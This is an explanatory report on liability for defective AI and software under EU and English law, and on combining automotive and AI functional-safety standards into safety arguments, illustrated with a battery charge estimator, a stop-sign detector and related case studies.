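A liability gap exists when an injured person bears the loss because nobody is legally liable for it. Legal liability and moral blame can each exist without the other. Burton and colleagues examined English law, including the 1987 statute that implemented the EU's old product liability directive, and found several obstacles for claimants. Software supplied without a physical medium probably didn't count as a product, and manufacturers could escape liability for defects that arose after they had supplied the product. The EU has since removed both obstacles from its own law, but the reform doesn't bind the UK.

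### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and the old directive still covers earlier ones. The original text said "after 9 December 2026", which would have left products first sold on that day under neither directive. A correction in May 2026 closed this gap.

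The new directive expressly counts software as a product. The model is a component, whether it is regarded as software or as a digital service that the app needs to work. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of private data.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of other products likely to be used with it and, if the product's purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to prevent it. The patient could argue that an infection-warning app that misses 30% of infections is defective, especially if it used to miss 10%. A product isn't defective merely because a better version exists, so the patient would have to base the argument on what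 patients could expect.

The app company can't avoid liability by blaming the supplier's update. A manufacturer is also liable for defective components integrated into its product within its control, and control includes consenting to updates that others supply. The usual defence that the defect arose after sale doesn't apply if the cause was software, an update or a lack of necessary safety updates within the manufacturer's control. The company therefore risks liability both by accepting updates untested and by refusing all of them.

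The supplier is also liable if its model was defective and made the app defective, but it has a good defence if the app's design caused the defect. It would argue that the new model distinguishes infected from clean wounds better than the old one, and that the app company chose the threshold. The app company would reply that the supplier changed the meaning of the scores without notice. The supplier probably has the stronger case, unless it had promised stable scores. If both are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either. If the supplier is outside the EU, the patient may be able to claim from its importer or authorised representative.

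The companies can then divide the compensation between themselves under national law. A small software supplier can agree with the manufacturer by contract that the manufacturer won't recover any of it from the supplier. Neither company can limit by contract what it owes the patient.

Proving a defect in a neural network would be difficult for someone recovering from sepsis, and the directive helps in several ways:

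- Once her claim is plausible, a court can order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and records of the model's versions. If a defendant fails to do so, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the app breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the harm.
- Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
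- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, she need only show that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely.

The last rule could be decisive here. A score of 52 isn't an obvious malfunction, and the supplier may have deleted the old model, in which case nobody could run her photograph through it again. The defendants can rebut all these presumptions. For example, the app company might show that she was already so ill when she took the photograph that an alert would have made no difference. A court may also reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault, but not because the clinic also made a mistake.

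Manufacturers also have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This wouldn't help the app company, because a simple test with old photographs would have revealed the problem. The defence could help in other cases, but countries may exclude it under certain conditions.

### Compliance with one law and breach of another

Suppose the app company followed device law but breached the AI Act's accuracy requirement. The patient could use the breach to establish a presumption of defect, because the requirement is mandatory and protects against this kind of harm. The company could try to rebut the presumption with the clinical evidence it collected under device law, but that evidence would be weak because it came from tests of the old model.

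Not every breach creates this presumption. If the app company and the supplier never signed the agreement that Article 25(4) requires, a court might well treat that as a breach of a rule about cooperation between companies, not of a safety requirement for the app. IEC 62304 and ISO 26262 are voluntary, so departing from them doesn't by itself create the presumption. A claimant could still cite them to show what a careful manufacturer would have done.

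Compliance doesn't prove that a product is safe. A company has a defence if a defect is due to compliance with legal requirements, but no law required the app company to leave its threshold at 60. Under the older law, Burton and colleagues thought it difficult to argue that a product was defective if it met the relevant regulatory standards. Under the new directive, a court considers safety requirements among other circumstances, so compliance is still useful evidence, but the court can find a defect despite it.

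The gaps in safety law therefore affect compensation as well. If a carmaker trains its sign-reading model on unsuitable data, an injured pedestrian, unlike the patient with the wound app, can't rely on a breach of the AI Act's data requirements, because those requirements don't apply directly to cars. The pedestrian may still win compensation another way, but would have to prove more.

Whether an update counts as a substantial modification also affects how long claims can be brought. Under the Product Liability Directive, claims normally expire ten years after a product goes on the market, but a substantial modification restarts the period. The directive uses the definition in product safety law where there is one. It has no rule for an update that is a substantial modification under the AI Act but not under device law, or the reverse.

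### Claims against the clinic

If a nurse had examined the photograph and negligently missed the infection, the clinic would normally have been liable for its employee's mistake. An app isn't an employee, so under the English law that Burton and colleagues studied, the clinic would be liable only for its own negligence, such as choosing an unsuitable app. A clinic could therefore reduce its liability by replacing nurses with software, even if the software were worse.

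One proposal is to make organisations liable for their autonomous systems as if the systems were employees. The reasoning is that stronger claims against manufacturers aren't enough, because an organisation would still have a legal incentive to choose a machine over an employee. That incentive may be weaker than the proposal assumes, since a manufacturer that has to pay more compensation will probably charge more to a clinic that buys its app. But if every customer pays the same price, a clinic that uses the app carefully gets no reward for doing so.

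The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, let courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. It could have applied to a clinic as well as to a manufacturer.

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. One of the Greens compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer would have to pay. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. Neither argument quite fits, because the Product Liability Directive already treats defective software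 much like a defective charger, while the AI Act doesn't give injured people a right to compensation. People still lack help with claims against organisations that use AI carelessly, and with claims for harm that the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover, such as discrimination. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the Parliament, also discuss the gaps left by the withdrawal.

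### Late national laws

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Product Liability Directive into national law. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, an article on the German technology site ifun.de, says the new law will cover apps, software and AI systems from that date. In Austria, a draft was open for comment until 12 November, but five days before the deadline the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

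A directive can't by itself impose duties on private companies, so until Austria passes a law implementing it, someone hurt there by a faulty update would have to sue under the existing statute. The courts must interpret that statute, as far as its wording allows, in line with the directive.

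## Combining standards in one safety argument: a battery charge estimator

When separate teams apply separate standards, a hazard can end up assigned to neither team. One remedy is to use several standards in a single safety argument. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) at RISE, a Swedish research institute, tried this with ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*. Their example is a learned component that estimates an electric car's battery charge.

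The car uses the battery charge estimate to prevent overcharging. If the estimate is too low, the car may keep charging a full battery, which then heats up. In the worst case, gas from the battery escapes into the passenger compartment.

Conventional estimators count the current that flows in and out, check the battery's voltage at rest and apply a physical model. Temperature, age and discharge rate complicate the calculation, so developers have turned to machine learning. The study used an existing neural network that takes 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature and outputs the battery's charge as a percentage.

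### A simple monitor beside the network

Skoglund and colleagues pair the network with a conventional monitoring program, which uses voltage and temperature to block any output that could lead to dangerous overheating. Engineers call this arrangement a safety cage.

The cage also makes it clear where each standard applies. ISO 26262 applies to the whole function in the car, the monitor, and the ordinary software that prepares the readings. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the network and the AI system that contains it. Engineers can then assign the strictest safety requirements to the monitor, which is simple enough to check by traditional methods. This works only if the monitor can step in whenever the network fails dangerously. Otherwise, the network has to meet some of those requirements itself.

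The team took ISO 26262's list of ways a sensor signal can go wrong and assigned each countermeasure to the monitor or the network, which left three concerns for the network.

| Concern about the network | Errors it covers | Did the study test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting misbehaviour while the car is in use | Estimate stuck at a plausible value, or oscillating | No |
| Comparing the output with expected behaviour on test patterns | Estimate stuck, or off by a constant amount | In part |
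| Responding correctly to invalid readings | Signals outside the valid range | No |

The team added that the training data must represent real use, and that someone must keep checking this after sale. The team set no limit on the estimate's error, so the three concerns are not yet requirements that a supplier could test against.

### What the tests found

The computer in the experiments stored each reading as 64 bits, and a hardware fault can leave a bit stuck at 0 or 1. The team tested 62 of the 64 bits, setting each one to 0 and then to 1 for all three inputs, a total of 372 combinations. It then compared the network's estimates with those from correct data. Faults in the voltage readings caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature.

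The readings were scaled to between 0 and 1. If the eleventh bit sticks at 1, a voltage of 0.4 becomes 1.6. If the tenth bit sticks at 0, a voltage of 0.8 becomes 0.05. A simple range check would catch the first error but not the second. The second error is probably also more dangerous, because a low voltage normally indicates an emptier battery.

Some faults stayed hidden for much of the discharge. The eleventh voltage bit, stuck at 1, caused large errors only below about 44% charge, because the bit was already 1 above that level. A short test on a full battery would have missed this fault. Engineers also can't predict the effect of a fault from the size of the input error alone. Bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature data most, yet temperature faults changed the estimates least.

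These results show that the network needs protection from faulty inputs. They don't show that the monitor provides it, because Skoglund and colleagues left testing the monitor for later, even though the safety argument depends on it. They also measured the size of the errors but not their direction, so the measurements don't show how many of the faults would have led to overcharging.

The data covered only discharging, but the hazard arises during charging. The team still considers the results illustrative, because an estimate that is too low at the end of a drive is still too low when charging begins. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but a carmaker would need charging data. It would also need to test a frozen sensor, which repeats one plausible value, whereas a stuck bit produces wrong readings that keep changing.

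### Why the study left out ISO 21448

Skoglund and colleagues consider ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 sufficient for a system without complex sensors such as cameras, radar or lidar. They consider ISO 21448 necessary only when a function depends on such sensors.

But a network can be inadequate even if its sensors are simple. The network in the study performs well on data recorded at 25°C. If it underestimated the charge at −10°C, the car would overcharge the battery even though every sensor worked.

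The two standards would cover part of this problem. An ISO 26262 analysis would identify overcharging as a hazard, and ISO/PAS 8800 addresses wrong outputs from a network that works as built. ISO 21448 would add a systematic search for the conditions that trigger the error, and a limit on how often it may happen. Leaving out ISO 21448 is defensible in a short case study but would be risky as a general rule for parts with simple sensors.

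### The British stop-sign example

The British Standards Institution (BSI) published a worked example of ISO/PAS 8800 with the opposite emphasis. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) follows a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car from requirements to testing. Hawkins considers only errors that occur when nothing is broken, and assumes that someone else handles hardware and software faults in the computer that runs the network.

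Unlike the battery study, the example has numerical requirements. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. A further requirement, whose wording is unclear, seems to allow false detections in at most 1% of frames. At ten frames a second, that would be one every ten seconds on average, so other software in the car has to filter them out.

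A detector that found 19 of 20 signs in every frame but never found the twentieth would meet the 95% figure, although a car that relied on it could drive past that sign. Hawkins starts from a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, which is the right measure, but gives neither that number nor the calculation that leads to 95%. Werling and colleagues found the same step, from accidents to component errors, missing in the car standards.

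Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. The score reflects missed signs, false signs and inaccurate positions together, so an improvement in one can hide a decline in another. Hawkins says the developer must justify the threshold against each original requirement.

The detector must reach 0.90 in varying rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The listed levels of these conditions make 1,728 combinations, and the data must include every viable one. With 43 sign types, that could mean more than 74,000 cases, but the dataset has about 52,000 images. Some combinations can't occur, and Hawkins fills gaps with synthetic images. Even so, many combinations would have one image or none.

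In the final test, the chosen network kept its score above 0.90 until artificial haze reached 0.5 on the test's scale. The stated aim was to match a competent human driver in fog, but Hawkins gives no human result for comparison.

| | Battery estimator | Stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Errors studied | Faulty inputs | Bad conditions, with nothing broken |
| Role of ISO 21448 | Left out | Used in the vehicle analysis that comes first |
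| Numerical limits | None | For detection, false alarms and position |
| Main open question | Does the monitor work? | How many signs may the car miss? |

A complete argument for either component would need both kinds of test. Both examples follow ISO/PAS 8800, so two teams can use the same document and still cover different hazards.

### Matching clauses in a table

The simplest way to combine standards is to list their clauses side by side. A company can then do shared work once and see which requirements appear in only one standard. ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) maps its layers, such as system and component, to those of ISO 26262 and ISO/IEC 22989, a standard on AI terminology.

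For the battery estimator, such a table would have a row for hazard analysis, with an entry under ISO 26262 and a blank under ISO/PAS 8800. The row for training data would have a blank under ISO 26262 and an entry under ISO/PAS 8800. The blanks show which document a team can't do without.

Clause matching misses hazards that no clause mentions, because they get no row. It can also mislead when two documents use a word differently, as the AI Act and medical device law do with "validation".

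A table also has no effect unless a company uses it. For their master's thesis, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed people in the industry. Some knew ISO/PAS 8800, but their organisations mostly had no formal framework for following it. The thesis includes its own table, which rates how prominent selected clauses are in each phase of development.

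### One assurance case for every standard

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks the claim that the system is safe into smaller claims. Work done under any standard can then serve as evidence for these.

UL 4600, a US standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, takes this approach. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes it as a framework that other standards fit into. According to its scope statement in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, conformance with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can support the safety case. UL adds the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434.

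This could help with the altered road sign. UL 4600 covers both accidental and malicious physical acts, so one argument has to deal with both mud and stickers. Neither team could ignore the sign just because its own standard leaves out the cause.

But a manufacturer can write a safety case that looks complete for a poor product. UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that the standard sets no pass mark and no acceptable level of risk. The standard describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and design teams are expected to add to its lists of topics. It also doesn't apply to cars that a person drives or supervises, which excludes hands-off driving and most cars with a battery estimator. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the latest change in scope, the addition of driverless trucks.

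AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is a method for the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Each of its six stages (scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment) produces a piece of the argument. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) adapted the method for systems that learn by trial and error.

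Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle. A hazard study found that about 20 time steps in an unsafe zone could put the goods at substantial risk, so the team made 20 steps the limit. The later stages cover training the vehicle to stay within that limit and checking that it does. AMLAS assumes that its initial requirements are correct. If the hazard study had overlooked the unsafe zones, the team could have built a sound safety argument from an incomplete list of requirements.

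Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby developed, addresses this problem by requiring engineers to challenge their own claims. Alongside claims and evidence, the case includes defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false. Engineers must refute each one or openly accept the remaining risk.

For the battery, the claim might be that the monitor prevents overcharging whatever the network does. A good defeater is that the network and the monitor may depend on the same voltage sensor. If that sensor reads too low, the network underestimates the charge and the monitor detects no problem. Engineers could address this by giving the monitor its own sensor, but Skoglund and colleagues don't say whether theirs would have one.

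A defeater helps only if somebody thinks of it. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, point out that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to check that a case covers everything relevant. They propose reviewing each phase of development under six headings: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. The "environment" heading might prompt someone to ask about cold batteries, but it doesn't specifically require the question.

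### Starting from control instead of failure

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, engineers start by listing the accidents they want to prevent, rather than the parts that could break. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls what. For each command in the diagram, they ask how it could be unsafe, then look for causes. The command "charge the battery" might give the following results.

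| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | The estimate is too high, so the car doesn't charge enough and stops on a motorway |
| The controller gives it when it shouldn't | Fast charging begins while the battery is very cold |
| The timing is wrong | Charging begins before the cooling system is running |
| It lasts too long | Charging continues after the battery is full |

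The problem in the last row can occur without any fault. In Skoglund and colleagues' setup, the network produced one estimate for every 300 readings. If a car took one reading a second, an estimate could be five minutes old. On a charger that adds three percentage points a minute, the battery's charge could by then be 15 points higher than the estimate. The estimate would have been right when the network made it, so testing accuracy alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

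STPA would therefore suit hazards that fall between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, because engineers don't have to decide in advance whether something is a fault. Its main weaknesses are that the analysis is only as good as the diagram and that it doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is. The carmaker would still have to set a limit on wrong estimates and test against it.

### General guidance on AI in safety functions

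*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) is meant for every sector. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions. The battery estimator with its monitor resembles the second case.

A recent application, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), explains the classification. Engineers first choose one of six usage levels, including A1, where the AI makes automated decisions within a safety function, and D, where it has no part in the safety function and can't affect it. They then choose a technology class. Existing techniques are enough to develop and review a Class I system, only partly enough for Class II, and not suitable for Class III.

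If the battery monitor could stop every dangerous error, the network might qualify for level D, and existing methods of reducing risk would be enough. But level D would be hard to justify if the monitor and the network depend on the same voltage sensor. The classification is useful because it makes engineers state how much depends on the AI, but a team that trusts its monitor too much will choose too lenient a level.

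Unlike TR 5469, its successor TS 22440 will set requirements. These will be in the first of its three parts, and the other two will contain guidance and examples. ISO registered all three parts as committee drafts in February 2026, and comments on the examples closed on 11 April, according to the project entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* (ISO, 2026). The hydrogen paper still described TS 22440 as under development in October.

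According to DIN's summary, engineers should use the requirements in TS 22440 together with the applicable functional safety standards. Once finished, TS 22440 will therefore add to the documents engineers use, though a supplier that sells the same detector to carmakers and machine builders could reuse some of its work.

### The EU's planned joint standards

The EU wants standards that serve both the AI Act and product law, so that companies don't have to duplicate tests, documents and reports. In recital 21 of the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council of the EU say the Commission should request these standards "without undue delay". The standards bodies should build them from harmonised standards that already exist under each law.

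For a lift company, such a standard might describe one test of the door detector, with passengers of different sizes and in poor light. Passing it could count as evidence under both lift law and the AI Act. This would help the company more than the Commission's power under Article 2(13) to relax duplicated duties, because the company would know exactly which test to run.

The plan has hardly begun. No request for joint standards appears to have been public by early December 2026. The AI Act's standards on data and accuracy also don't exist yet, so standards bodies can't combine them with those for lifts.

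In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards are developed. This matters particularly for joint standards, because whoever merges two requirements into one test also decides which parts of each to drop. Patients or lift passengers have little chance to object if they can't follow the discussion.

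### Do joint analyses find more hazards?

None of these works compared the hazards found by two teams analysing the same component, one using separate standards and the other a joint method. Skoglund and colleagues had no second team. Hawkins set out to illustrate a process, and Imrie and colleagues demonstrated theirs with a simulation. The thesis draws on people's accounts of how they work, which can't show what they overlooked.

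Researchers have compared STPA with failure-based methods on the same systems, and the results tend to overlap without being identical. This is a reason to use more than one method, but it doesn't show that merging the analyses required by several standards finds hazards that careful separate analyses would miss.

The battery examples don't show this either. Engineers who follow ISO 26262 should already look for single causes that disable two safeguards, so a good team would find the shared voltage sensor without Assurance 2.0. A search for triggering conditions under ISO 21448 should identify the cold battery, and an ordinary timing requirement could prevent the outdated estimate.

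The better argument for a joint analysis is that somebody has to do each of these checks. Skoglund and colleagues explained why they left out ISO 21448, but a busy supplier might leave it out without explanation. A reviewer of a single assurance case could at least notice that no evidence covers charging in winter, although it is unknown how often reviewers notice such gaps.

Manufacturers could use data they already have to test whether a joint method predicts more incidents than separate standards. They could give several teams the design documents of an older component, have half the teams apply the standards separately and half use a joint method, and count how many of the component's later field incidents each team predicted. The teams mustn't know the component's history, and the comparison should include the hours each team spent, because a joint method that takes twice as long ought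 to predict more incidents.
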